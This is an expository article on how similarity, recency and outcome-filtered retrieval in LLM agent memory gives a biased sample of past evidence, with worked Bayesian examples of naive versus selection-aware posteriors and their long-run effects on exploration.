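# Retrieval-based agent memory as a biased sample of past evidence

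## How agents retrieve memories, and what the question is

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command, querying a database or answering a customer, and reads the results as text. An agent that works for months on one codebase or for one person builds up a long history, meaning the full record of the situations it met, the actions it took and the outcomes that followed. The model can read only its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Long-running agents therefore usually keep a memory store, an external record of past interactions. For each new task, a retrieval rule selects a few entries from the store and adds them to the prompt. These entries are a sample of the agent's past, and they are almost never selected at random.

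Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant with no memory store that rediscovers the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks depend on one another across sessions, task completion fell from over 80 percent to roughly 45 percent when agents relied on a long context alone instead of an active memory. Rolling summaries save space, but repeated compression tends to drop rare details, such as an instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly.

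Agents still need to select what goes into the context window, even as windows get bigger. A language model relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so the number of relations grows with the square of the text's length. The trade publication The Decoder calls the result "context rot", meaning that a model finds the right information less reliably as the number of tokens in the window grows.

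### One retrieval, step by step

An agent that repairs failed nightly software builds might write a memory entry after each repair. Zeng, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents*, compared several forms of entry, including raw chunks of text, single facts, subject-relation-object triples and summaries, and found that different forms suited different tasks. In this example, the entry is a plain sentence, "The build timed out, the agent cleared the cache, and the build passed." An embedding model, which is a type of neural network, converts the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get vectors that lie close together. The store keeps both the sentence and its vector.

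When the build fails again tonight, the agent writes a query from the error message and its current goal, and the same embedding model converts the query into a vector. The system then scores every stored entry. The simplest score is the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and the entry's, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The system keeps the k entries with the highest scores, a procedure called top-k retrieval. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) describes using a fixed k for every query as the most common convention. The system pastes the k entries it kept, called the retrieved set, into the prompt, and the model writes its next action.

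Some systems retrieve memories once per task. Most production systems, according to *SemaClaw* (2026), retrieve at the start and again whenever the agent asks. Even a simple design can produce large gains. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model the most similar past runs from a fixed bank. The model reached 83.6 percent success in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, compared with 29.9 percent without examples. However, the bank held runs by a scripted expert, so the result shows the benefit of good examples and leaves open how well an agent learns from its own past runs, which vary in quality.

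The pipeline gives the agent no information about the memories it leaves out. For example, a prompt may include five successful cache clears with no indication that the store also holds a dozen failed ones.

### Scoring rules

Most agent memory frameworks score memories by their similarity to the query by default, according to the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). This works well when a request names the people or events it concerns, and *Memory Tax* (2026) found that plain similarity retrieval scores high on several benchmarks for personal assistants. It does worse when connecting a memory to the request requires outside knowledge. *Jetriever* (2026), which promotes its own retriever, gives an example in which similarity search misses a memory that is relevant only because macarons contain almond flour.

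The best-known alternative comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which described a simulated town of 25 characters. Each character's memory stream recorded everything it perceived, and the system scored each memory by a weighted sum:

score = a · recency + b · importance + c · relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity just described. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when it writes the memory. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 per hour of game time, halving in a little under six days. The system rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and, in the original implementation, gives each a weight of 1. A routine event from this morning can therefore outrank an event from last month that is closely related to the query.

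The recency clock restarts each time the system retrieves a memory, so each retrieval makes the next one more likely.

Papers disagree about how widely this formula is used. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use it, whereas *Learning What to Remember* (2026) finds that most frameworks inherit plain similarity ranking, and the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls similarity the dominant paradigm. More sources therefore support the view that plain similarity is the norm. Some systems do still use the three-part score, including *AURA* (2026), which weights recency at 0.3, importance at 0.4 and relevance at 0.3. Other designs revise the importance term as the agent runs. *MEMOIR* (2026), for example, updates it based on how the model uses each memory.

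Whether a memory is stored can also depend on the outcome of the run. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* lists some systems that store only successes, such as AgentRR and AWM, which distill plans from successful runs, and others that contrast successes with failures. Deletion also filters memories, because stores that run short of space drop the oldest, least used or least important entries, and later queries can't retrieve them.

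A newer family of rules learns from reward which memories to fetch. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first shortlists the entries whose similarity to the query passes a threshold, then ranks them by a weighted average of similarity and a learned value Q, which estimates the reward that follows when the entry is in the prompt. After each task, the system moves Q toward the observed reward r by the rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where α sets the step size. MemRL beat the strongest competing memory system by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved at least once. But only entries that reached the prompt get an update, so an entry that fails early through bad luck drops in the ranking and is less likely to have its Q corrected. When *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) ran a version of MemRL, the prompt labeled each memory as a success or a failure and gave its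 Q and number of updates, which is more than most prompts include.

Commercial products mix these approaches with others that have no formula. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude list a directory of memory files and open the ones it selects. The Claude apps use retrieval to search past chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. OpenAI began with a list of saved memories for ChatGPT in 2024 and by 2026 had moved to the third version of Dreaming, a system that synthesizes memories from conversations. We can compute which entries a scoring formula retrieves, but when a model picks its own files, we can't directly compute an entry's inclusion probability, meaning the chance that it is retrieved.

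### A choice between two remedies

The build-repair agent can clear the cache (A) or pin a library to an older version (B). Each remedy works with a fixed but unknown probability, and the agent learns only whether the one it tried worked. A repeated choice like this is called a bandit, after the slot machine, and the options are called arms. Suppose the agent's history contains 24 tries of A with 12 successes, and 6 tries of B with 5 successes.

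A prior is a belief about the two success rates before any data. Here the prior is flat, so it treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data, so after s successes in n tries the belief about a rate p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. This updated belief is the posterior, and its mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 13/26, or 0.50, for A and 6/8, or 0.75, for B. The posterior for B is more spread out because B has only 6 tries, while A has 24. The posterior based on the whole history is called the full posterior, and under it the probability that B is the better remedy is about 91 percent.

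If the true success rates are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, each use of A yields 0.3 fewer successes on average than a use of B. Over the agent's 24 uses of A, the expected shortfall is 7.2 successes. Regret is this total shortfall compared with always taking the best action. To keep regret low, an agent must try each action often enough to learn which is best, then mostly stop trying the others.

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, handles this trade-off by having the agent draw one plausible environment from the posterior, here one success rate for each arm, and act as if the draw were true. With the counts above, it would choose B about 91 percent of the time. An arm with few tries has a wide posterior, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tried again. The usual guarantees of low regret assume that the draws come from the full posterior.

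### In-context learning as Bayesian updating

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. One hypothesis is that this ability approximates Bayesian updating. The argument starts from training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of text from a vast number of sources, each with its own regularities. The text seldom announces its source. The best possible predictor would therefore weigh each candidate source by its posterior probability given the text so far, and average their predictions:

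P(next | context) = Σ P(next | source, context) × P(source | context)

A well-trained network should come close to this, at least on text that resembles its training data. With all 30 repairs in the prompt, it would predict that A works about half the time and B about three-quarters of the time. Logs of agent actions may lie far from the training data, and real models may not match the ideal. Still, the hypothesis gives a clear standard for perfect reasoning from a prompt. The standard has a gap, because a model that updates perfectly on the retrieved set but treats it as the whole history arrives at the naive posterior. To do better, it would need information about how the entries got into the prompt.

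### The question, and three faults

Du describes the purpose of agent memory as keeping a sufficient statistic, a summary that yields the same posterior as the full data. Top-k retrieval instead scores entries one at a time, and the usual scores don't measure whether the chosen entries have the same proportions as the rest. So the question is when the naive posterior differs from the full posterior in a way that changes what the agent does. The question also concerns the long run, because each action adds an entry to the store that the rule later retrieves from. An agent that acts on a skewed belief may never gather the evidence that would correct it, and may not explore enough to find the best action.

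Agents with memory also go wrong for other reasons, which need different remedies. One reason is too little evidence. Suppose the rule drew a uniform subsample, in which every past interaction had the same chance of inclusion, but drew only three entries, and these happened to be cache clears with one success. The naive posterior then has a mean of 0.40 for A and stays flat for B. It estimates the success rates poorly, but it is also uncertain enough that posterior sampling would still try B 60 percent of the time. Other draws would err in other directions, and a larger k would shrink the error. Some real agents seem to be short of evidence in this way. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a strong model kept improving as the number of remembered guidelines in its prompt rose from none to all 191, and it solved 16 more tasks with all of them than with none, although a weak model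 did best with about 29.

Unrepresentative evidence can reverse the ranking of the two arms. If the rule retrieves only successes, the retrieved set holds 12 successes for A, 5 for B and no failures. The naive posterior mean is then 0.93 for A and 0.86 for B. Both means are too high, and A now ranks above B. Posterior sampling would choose B only 32 percent of the time, down from 91 percent. Every entry in the prompt is true, but A ranks higher because the agent used it four times as often and so accumulated more successes. More data does not fix this, because with ten times as many tries in the same proportions, the probability that B is better is nearly 100 percent under the full posterior but about 30 percent under the naive one. A reasoner who knew about the filter would not count the missing failures in favor of either arm. Its belief would be the selection-aware posterior, which combines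 the retrieved set with knowledge of how the rule selected it. Some selection is harmless even without that knowledge, and statisticians call such selection ignorable.

Agents can also reason badly from evidence they already have in context. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a pilot with gpt-4.1-mini in which agents had the correct fact in context but failed to act on it in 45 to 53 percent of cases. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) illustrates the same failure with an assistant that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. A more capable model may well fix this, but it does not fix a skewed retrieved set, because, as *Jetriever* puts it, a model "cannot reason over evidence that retrieval never surfaces". A model that is better at following its prompt will also follow a skewed prompt more closely.

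An experiment can distinguish errors caused by bad reasoning, too little evidence and biased selection by showing one model the full history, a uniform subsample, and a retrieved set of the same size as the subsample. Errors that appear even with the full history point to bad reasoning, provided the history is short enough that its length doesn't cause them. Errors that appear with the subsample but not with the full history point to too little evidence. If the model does well on uniform subsamples but badly on the retrieved set, the selection is at fault.

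## When a retrieved subset gives the wrong posterior

Let θ stand for everything the agent doesn't know about its environment, such as the success rates of its remedies. Each past interaction i has a situation xᵢ, an action aᵢ and an outcome rᵢ, and a model of outcomes gives the probability p(rᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ, θ) of each outcome. For a history H of n interactions, the full posterior is

p(θ | H) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ p(rᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ, θ), multiplying over all n interactions.

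The naive posterior has the same form, but its product runs only over the retrieved set S. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, use this formula to model people who treat what they remember as everything that happened, and find that the resulting errors can last indefinitely.

The selection-aware posterior also has to allow for what the rest of the store might contain. Let H_S be the retrieved interactions, let M be one possible content of the unretrieved ones, and let q(S | H_S, M) be the probability that the rule picks S from a store holding both. Then

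p(θ | H_S, S) ∝ p(θ) × Σ p(H_S, M | θ) × q(S | H_S, M), adding over every possible M.

If q does not depend on what M contains, it factors out of the sum as a constant and does not affect the posterior. If q does depend on M, the absence of an entry is evidence, which the naive posterior omits. To isolate the effect of the retrieval rule, we assume for now that the agent chose its past actions on a fixed schedule, regardless of earlier outcomes.

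### When the rule drops out of the calculation

Statisticians have long faced this problem in surveys with unanswered questions and trials with lost patients. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, showed that a Bayesian can ignore the process that removed the data under two conditions. First, the data must be missing at random, meaning that the probability of this pattern of gaps, given the remaining data, is the same whatever the missing values are. Second, the parameter of the removal process must be "distinct" from θ, so that learning how often entries are removed doesn't change the reasoner's beliefs about θ. Suppose a maintainer knows that a remedy is unreliable and therefore prunes its entries more heavily, without reading their outcomes. The pruned outcomes are missing at random, but the second condition fails because the number of missing entries carries information about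 the remedy. A uniform subsample meets both conditions. In the terminology reviewed in *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021), the entries it omits are missing completely at random.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), study a broader version of the condition, called coarsening at random, of which missing at random is a special case. An agent learns that the actual world lies in some set U of possible worlds. Naive updating deletes the worlds outside U and rescales the rest. This gives the right answer when

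P(the agent is shown U | world w) = P(the agent is shown U | world w′) for all w and w′ in U.

A retrieved memory can violate this condition even when it is true and relevant. Suppose that exactly one of three libraries breaks the nightly build, and each is equally likely a priori. A script has tested each library separately and stored the results, one failure and two passes. The agent suspects library 1 and queries its memory for the other two. The retrieval rule favors successes, so it returns one passing test from those two libraries. Tonight it returns the pass for library 3.

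The agent should change its suspect from library 1 to library 2, which now has probability 2/3. If library 2 is the culprit, the rule could return only the pass for library 3. If library 1 is the culprit, the rule could return the pass for either library 2 or library 3, and would return the one for library 3 half the time. The result the agent saw is therefore twice as likely if library 2 is the culprit. This is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host who knows where the car is opens a door with a goat behind it. Naive updating only rules out library 3 and gives libraries 1 and 2 a probability of one half each. That would be correct if the rule had drawn one of the three test results at random and happened to draw the pass for library 3.

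Naive updating still fails if we change how the rule breaks ties. Suppose the test of library 3 is the newest and the rule returns it whenever it can. On nights when the agent sees that entry, naive updating is right to give each remaining library a probability of one half. On the other nights the agent sees the pass for library 2, which can only happen if library 3 is the culprit, but naive updating still gives library 3 a probability of one half. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no protocol makes naive updating right for both replies in a puzzle with this structure. More generally, they show that naive updating is guaranteed to be right only when the possible observations never overlap. Retrieved sets overlap constantly, because the same state of the world is compatible with many selections from the store.

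Some procedures satisfy the condition. In one that Grünwald and Halpern describe, a sensor is picked without regard to the state of the world, and the agent then learns its reading. An agent with a memory store can do the equivalent by choosing which entries to fetch by their number or situation before it reads their outcomes.

An agent can't confirm that its memories are coarsened at random just by inspecting what it retrieves. Grünwald and Halpern recount an earlier theorem that any pattern of observations is compatible with coarsening at random. They add that this may require assigning probability zero to worlds the agent considers possible, so background knowledge can sometimes rule out coarsening at random when the observations can't. In practice, somebody has to examine the retrieval rule itself, which is hard when a model chooses which memory files to open. *Robust Probability Updating*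 (2015) proposes update rules for cases like this, in which naive updating fails and the selection mechanism is unknown.

### Selection by situation

Suppose the retrieval rule compares only situations, fetching past builds whose error messages resemble tonight's. Outcomes don't affect which builds it retrieves, so each retrieved outcome still follows p(r | x, a, θ), and the naive posterior equals the selection-aware one. It is wider than the full posterior because it uses less data, but selection doesn't bias it.

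This holds only if the model of outcomes is right. Suppose clearing the cache fixes 90 percent of failures on Linux and 30 percent on Windows. An agent that keeps a separate rate for each system can learn about Linux from twenty Linux entries without changing its belief about Windows. An agent that assumes a single rate for all builds will conclude from the same entries that clearing the cache nearly always works. This does no harm on a Linux build, and similarity search even helps there by fitting the single-rate model to the relevant cases. But the agent will be wrong if it records the conclusion as a general lesson and later applies it to Windows.

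Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes unchanged. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) notes that data missing at random can be treated as a case of it. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) summarizes the standard result, which comes from a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable, needs no correction if the model can express the true relation. It does need one if, for example, the true relation is a quadratic curve and the model allows only straight lines. The best line through y = x² for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is y = x − 1/6, which fits tolerably in that range but gives 2.8 at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

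The usual correction weights each observation by how common its situation is in the target population relative to the sample. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that leaving out these weights is more efficient when the model is right, but that using them is the best defense against certain worst-case errors in the model. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that when deep networks were trained on deliberately chosen examples, removing the selection bias gave better statistical estimators but sometimes worse networks. This is because, in a flexible model, each example mostly affects predictions near itself. A language model reading a prompt may behave differently from a network being trained, but the finding is still a reason to expect that selecting by similarity of situation causes the least trouble.

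Few retrieval systems select on the situation alone, because the vector of a typical entry also reflects its action and outcome. A query such as "how to get the build to pass" then lies closer to the successes than to the failures, even if no one intended to filter on outcomes. A system can avoid this by computing the vector only from the description of the situation and storing the action and outcome beside it.

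### Selection by outcome

If an action succeeded 60 times in 100, and the rule retrieves every success and a quarter of the failures, the prompt holds 60 successes and 10 failures. With a uniform prior, the posterior for a rate after s successes and f failures is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). The naive posterior here is therefore Beta(61, 11), with a mean of 61/72, or 0.85, and a standard deviation of 0.042. The observed rate of 0.6 lies about six standard deviations below that mean, so the agent would treat the correct figure as practically impossible.

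A reasoner who knows the filter can undo it. If it also knows that there were 100 tries, the calculation is trivial, because the rule retrieves every success and the 30 missing entries must be failures. If it doesn't know the number of tries, it can use the fact that a retrieved entry is a success with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)/4) = 4p / (1 + 3p).

Setting this equal to the retrieved share of successes, 60/70, gives p = 0.6.

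| Belief about the success rate | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| Naive posterior, 70 filtered entries | 0.85 | 0.042 |
| Selection-aware posterior, number of tries known | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| Selection-aware posterior, number of tries unknown | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Naive posterior, typical uniform subsample of 70 | 0.60 | 0.057 |

The naive posterior is narrower than the full posterior, even though it uses fewer entries, because a posterior over a rate narrows as the rate approaches 1. An agent that used the posterior's width to decide whether to investigate further would get no warning that the posterior is wrong.

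How much harm this does depends on the decision. For every action with a success-or-failure outcome, the filter multiplies the odds of success in the retrieved set by four. In the long run, an action that succeeds 60 percent of the time appears to succeed 86 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 50 percent of the time appears to succeed 80 percent of the time. An agent choosing between these two would still choose correctly, because their order is unchanged. The agent can choose wrongly when one option is unaffected by the filter, such as handing the build to an engineer who is known to fix 82 percent of failures. The 60 percent action now looks better than the engineer, and choosing it lowers the chance of success by 22 percentage points. Any action with a true success rate between about 53 and 82 percent would cause the same mistake. Decisions about when to stop, ask for help or fall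 back on a default are all open to this error because they compare a remembered rate with a fixed standard.

The order of the actions isn't always preserved. It fails when the filter removes a larger share of failures for some actions than for others. If the store has lost three quarters of the failures of an action with a 0.6 success rate but none of those of an action with a 0.8 success rate, the first action looks better, with an apparent success rate of 0.86. The order also fails when the rule drops every failure, as in the earlier case of 12 cache clears and 5 pinned libraries, because then only the number of successes distinguishes the actions. And it can fail when rewards aren't just success or failure. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 2, and another gives 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. A rule that keeps all the nonzero rewards and a quarter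 of the zeros raises the second action's apparent average to 3.1 and leaves the first action's at 2.

Counting each retrieved failure four times would also correct the estimate, because weighting entries by the inverse of their inclusion probability cancels the filter's effect. To do this, the system must record those probabilities. We can infer little from an ordinary log of what the agent retrieved and whether it succeeded. Behnam proves that when every retrieval fetches the same number of entries, it is impossible to determine from such a log how much any one memory contributed.

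A language model may be able to allow for missing evidence itself if it is told to consider what the gaps mean. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, tested a similar case by having models estimate the risk of dying in hospital from the records of 500 coronary care patients. Doctors order certain tests only when they suspect trouble, so the absence of such a test is weak evidence that the patient is at lower risk. The models made no use of the gaps, even when the prompt marked each one "Not measured", until an instruction told them to consider what the missing tests might mean. Newer models may need less prompting. But a retrieved set seldom marks what was left out, and a model can't allow for a filter that nothing in its prompt or training reveals.

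### Copies that pass for independent evidence

Entries that resemble the same query also tend to resemble one another, so top-k retrieval often returns near-duplicates. An agent may store a raw log, a summary and a lesson from a single repair and then retrieve all three. Suppose a remedy worked in six of ten repairs and the prompt contains three entries for each repair. The correct posterior is Beta(7, 5), with a standard deviation of 0.137. Counting every entry separately gives Beta(19, 13), with a standard deviation of 0.085. The mean barely changes, from 0.58 to 0.59, but the posterior is much too narrow, so an agent using posterior sampling will try the alternatives too rarely.

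Partial dependence is more common than exact copying. Ten retries during one network outage are ten separate events, but they share a cause. For measurements with normally distributed errors of equal size and correlation ρ, k dependent reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten retries are worth 1.8 independent tries, and no number of retries is ever worth more than 2.

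*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how current models handle this. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources that made three reports each. Every report was right 65 percent of the time, and the dependence among a source's reports ranged from none to complete. The prompt stated all the parameters, so each problem had an exact posterior. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to it. Where three agreeing reports from a source were worth 1.702 independent ones, the two models weighted them at 1.700 and 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5, running without extended reasoning, counted three verbatim copies as about 2.9 reports.

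Instructing models to count each source once helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it by about as much when they were independent. The instruction also made the two strongest models worse on independent reports, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. Those models needed a correct description of the dependence between reports. A memory store could supply part of that description by labeling entries that come from the same run.

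Exact repetition is probably easier to handle than a rewritten memory, which is harder to recognize as a copy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most models already discount exact repetition heavily, and warns that messages from agents sharing a model, a document collection or a tool may carry much less independent information than their number suggests. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models the run logs of two tools, each with at least 180 recorded runs, and told them that the more reliable tool had failed on the previous run. Even with that failure, it still had the better record. When the prompt also included a lesson that the same model had written from the failure, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

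The lesson contained no observation that wasn't already in the prompt. Its effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, a model might reasonably have taken a recent failure as a sign of a current fault, so some of those choices weren't clear errors. The effect was clear in Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four other models, while Nakayashiki could rule out a large effect in the Claude and GPT models.

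### Queries that name the intended action

Agents often decide roughly what to do and then search memory for support. A query such as "clearing the cache after a timeout" returns entries about clearing the cache. In the example of the two remedies, the agent would see all 24 tries of A and none of the 6 tries of B.

If the outcomes played no part in the selection and the prior treats the two rates as unrelated, the belief about A is exactly right. The belief about B is the prior, which is appropriate for an agent that has seen nothing about B. The naive posterior therefore again equals the selection-aware one, but the agent still lacks the evidence it needs to choose well. Posterior sampling now picks B half the time, down from about 91 percent under the full posterior. In general, posterior sampling with a flat prior picks the forgotten alternative with a probability of 1 minus the mean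 for the named action, so the better the named action looks, the less often the agent tries the alternative. An agent that always takes the action with the highest mean would never try B again once the mean for A passed 0.5.

Searching by situation first, and comparing the actions that turn up, avoids the problem. So does a separate query for each candidate action.

### When earlier outcomes guided the agent's choices

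The fixed rota has kept one difficulty out of sight. Real agents repeat what worked and abandon what didn't, so their choices carry traces of earlier outcomes. With the whole history in hand, this doesn't matter. *BFTS* (2026), a paper on posterior sampling, writes out the reason by splitting the probability of a history into three factors for each step:

p(situation | past) × p(action | past, situation) × p(outcome | situation, action, θ).

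The agent picks its action based on the past and the present situation, and has no other access to θ. Once the past is known, the middle factor is the same for every θ, so it cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior, and the agent's reasons for picking an action don't affect the result. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves a lemma that every algorithm that could have produced a given history leads to the same posterior.

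When part of the past is missing, the correct posterior can depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The textbook gives a two-round example. An agent tries A in round one and repeats it in round two only if it succeeded. Memory returns only round two, which records that A succeeded. The naive posterior for A is Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.67. But the agent would not have repeated A unless it had also succeeded in round one, so the correct posterior is Beta(3, 1), with a mean of 0.75. An agent that starts with B and switches to A only if B succeeds could leave an identical record of round two, but that record would imply an earlier success for B and no additional success for A.

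For a long-running agent, the worst case is an action that is absent from the retrieved records because it did badly. Suppose that restarting the build machine failed five times in January and the agent stopped trying it. In June, a recency rule retrieves the latest 50 repairs, and none of them is a restart. The full posterior for restarting has a mean of 0.14, but the naive posterior is flat, with a mean of 0.50, as if the agent had never tried it. If the best remedy is known to succeed 80 percent of the time, posterior sampling will choose a restart one time in five from the naive posterior and less than once in ten thousand times from the full one. The new failures will push the estimate down again until they too drop out of the latest 50 repairs. A reasoner who knew the agent's habits could avoid this by inferring from the absence of restarts that they had probably gone badly.

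Simple averages go wrong even when the log is complete. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that when data collection favors options that have done well so far, each option's average tends to understate its true value. An option that starts with good luck gets more tries, which pull its average back toward the truth. An option that starts with bad luck gets few, and its average stays low. For an agent that tries A and B once each and then gives a third try to whichever did better, with ties going to A, the expected error in A's average is

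−½ × μ_A × (1 − μ_A) × μ_B,

where μ_A and μ_B are the true rates. With rates of 0.5 and 0.8, the averages come out at 0.40 and, by the matching formula for B, 0.76.

The net error can have either sign. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping data collection at a favorable moment, or reporting only the option that looks best, pushes the average upward. An agent does the latter when it looks up the record of its most successful action.

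A posterior from the complete log avoids most of this because it accounts for the number of tries as well as the average. An option with an unlucky start gets few tries, so its posterior stays wide. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid on the general point that a posterior already conditions on all the data, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity of interest before or after seeing the results. However, *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) argues that an adjustment is still necessary when the prior is a non-informative default that doesn't describe how the true values arise. The flat priors in the examples here are defaults of that kind.

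### What a random subset loses

With a uniform subsample, the agent can ignore the retrieval rule when computing the posterior, but the result is less precise. The standard deviation of a posterior shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so 100 interactions drawn from 10,000 give a posterior about ten times as wide. For an action with 6,000 successes in 10,000 tries, the standard deviation rises from 0.005 to about 0.05. The agent can no longer distinguish a success rate of 0.60 from one of 0.58, but the wider posterior reflects that uncertainty.

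A biased filter has the opposite effect. If the earlier filter, which keeps all the successes and a quarter of the failures, is applied to the same 10,000 tries, the naive posterior rests on 7,000 entries. Its mean is still 0.86, and its standard deviation is 0.004. The error in the mean is about the same as it was with 100 tries, but it now equals about sixty standard deviations instead of six. The share of successes among just four randomly drawn entries has a typical error of 0.245, slightly less than the 0.257 error from the 7,000 filtered entries.

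A random subsample roughly preserves any imbalance in how often the agent tried each option. If the agent used A 9,500 times and B 500 times, a uniform subsample of 100 will hold about 95 tries of A and 5 of B. If B succeeds 80 percent of the time, the standard deviation of the belief about B rises from 0.018 with the full log to roughly 0.16 with the subsample. An action with only 100 tries in the log would be missing from more than a third of such subsamples, and the belief about it would then return to its prior, as happened with the restart. The subsample also leaves gaps in the past, so the agent's reasons for its choices no longer cancel. The 95 tries of A suggest that A had been doing well or that the agent was stuck in a habit, and the naive posterior doesn't account for either possibility.

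## Models of learners who recall selectively

An agent with a memory store retrieves from it for each task, acts on what it finds and writes the result back. Its regret depends on the long-run behavior of this loop, which economists have studied in people. Fudenberg and colleagues model a learner who remembers some experiences more often than others, updates as if those it remembers were the only ones, and takes the action that then looks best. The same model describes an agent that retrieves some experiences more often than others and doesn't correct for this when it uses its context.

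### Where a trusting learner ends up

Each past experience consists of a situation x, an action a and an outcome r. The memory function m gives the probability that the learner recalls an experience when it faces the current situation x′. This probability depends on how close x is to x′ under a similarity rule, and on r under a success filter. In every period, the learner draws a new set of memories, each independently of the others, and forms the naive posterior from them.

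Suppose the learner settles on a strategy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Its beliefs then concentrate on the environments θ that maximize

Σ f(x) × m(x, a, r; x′) × p*(r | x, a) × log p(r | x, a, θ),

adding over all situations x and outcomes r. Here f(x) is how often situation x arises, a is the action the strategy prescribes there, and p* is the true probability of the outcome. Without the factor m, the sum measures how well θ fits the long-run data. With it, the sum measures how well θ fits the data the learner recalls. The environments with the highest value are the memory-weighted likelihood maximizers. Doubling every recall probability leaves them unchanged, so only the relative probabilities matter.

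A strategy is a selective-memory equilibrium if, in every situation, its action is the best choice under some belief over these maximizers. The paper's first theorem is that if the learner's behavior settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner settles on a strategy that is not an equilibrium. As it repeats the strategy, its record grows without limit, and so does the number of experiences it recalls, because each has a fixed chance of recall. By the law of large numbers, the mix of recalled outcomes approaches the true mix reweighted by m. The learner's posterior then concentrates on the environments that best fit this reweighted mix, by a result Berk proved in 1966. Because the strategy is not an equilibrium, it isn't the best choice under any such belief, so the learner must eventually abandon it.

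The learner's behavior doesn't always settle. The learner might cycle between clearing the cache and pinning the library if the results of each make the other look better. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that behavior converges when the best-fitting environment is the same whichever action the learner takes and one action is clearly best in that environment. The theorem also covers a store that decides whether to keep an entry only when writing it.

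### Selection with no lasting effect

If every experience has the same chance m of being recalled, m drops out of the sum, and the learner ends up where perfect memory could also have led it. This holds even if the chance is only 1 percent, because the recalled sample still grows as the history does.

When the model of outcomes is right, selecting experiences by similarity of situation doesn't bias the posterior, and it is then also harmless in the long run. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the possible long-run strategies are exactly the self-confirming equilibria, which can also arise with perfect memory. In such an equilibrium, the learner's beliefs are correct about the actions it takes but may be wrong about those it doesn't take, and it does the best it can given its beliefs.

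In retrieval systems, similarity weighting can still change how fast the learner's beliefs converge, because a strict rule leaves few memories to learn from and a loose one brings in less similar cases. A learner with the wrong model can also converge to different beliefs, like the agent that assumed the same success rate on Linux and Windows.

Self-confirming equilibrium is also a weak guarantee. Suppose an agent always clears the cache, which works half the time, and believes that pinning the library works 40 percent of the time, when it actually works 80 percent of the time. The agent's observations all agree with its beliefs, yet it loses an average of 0.3 successes per task indefinitely. A perfect record of its past would not help, because it has never tried pinning. Harmless retrieval therefore does not solve the problem of exploration.

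### Recall that favors good outcomes

When recall favors good outcomes, the error is permanent. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, if the learner's actions don't affect the outcomes, a stronger tilt toward good memories never lowers its long-run estimate of the outcomes. A person who passes half of all tests, and recalls every pass but only 80 percent of the failures, comes to believe the pass rate is 5/9. As with the filtered failures in the build log, more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong figure. The learner also has little reason to suspect a mistake, because its model is consistent with everything it recalls.

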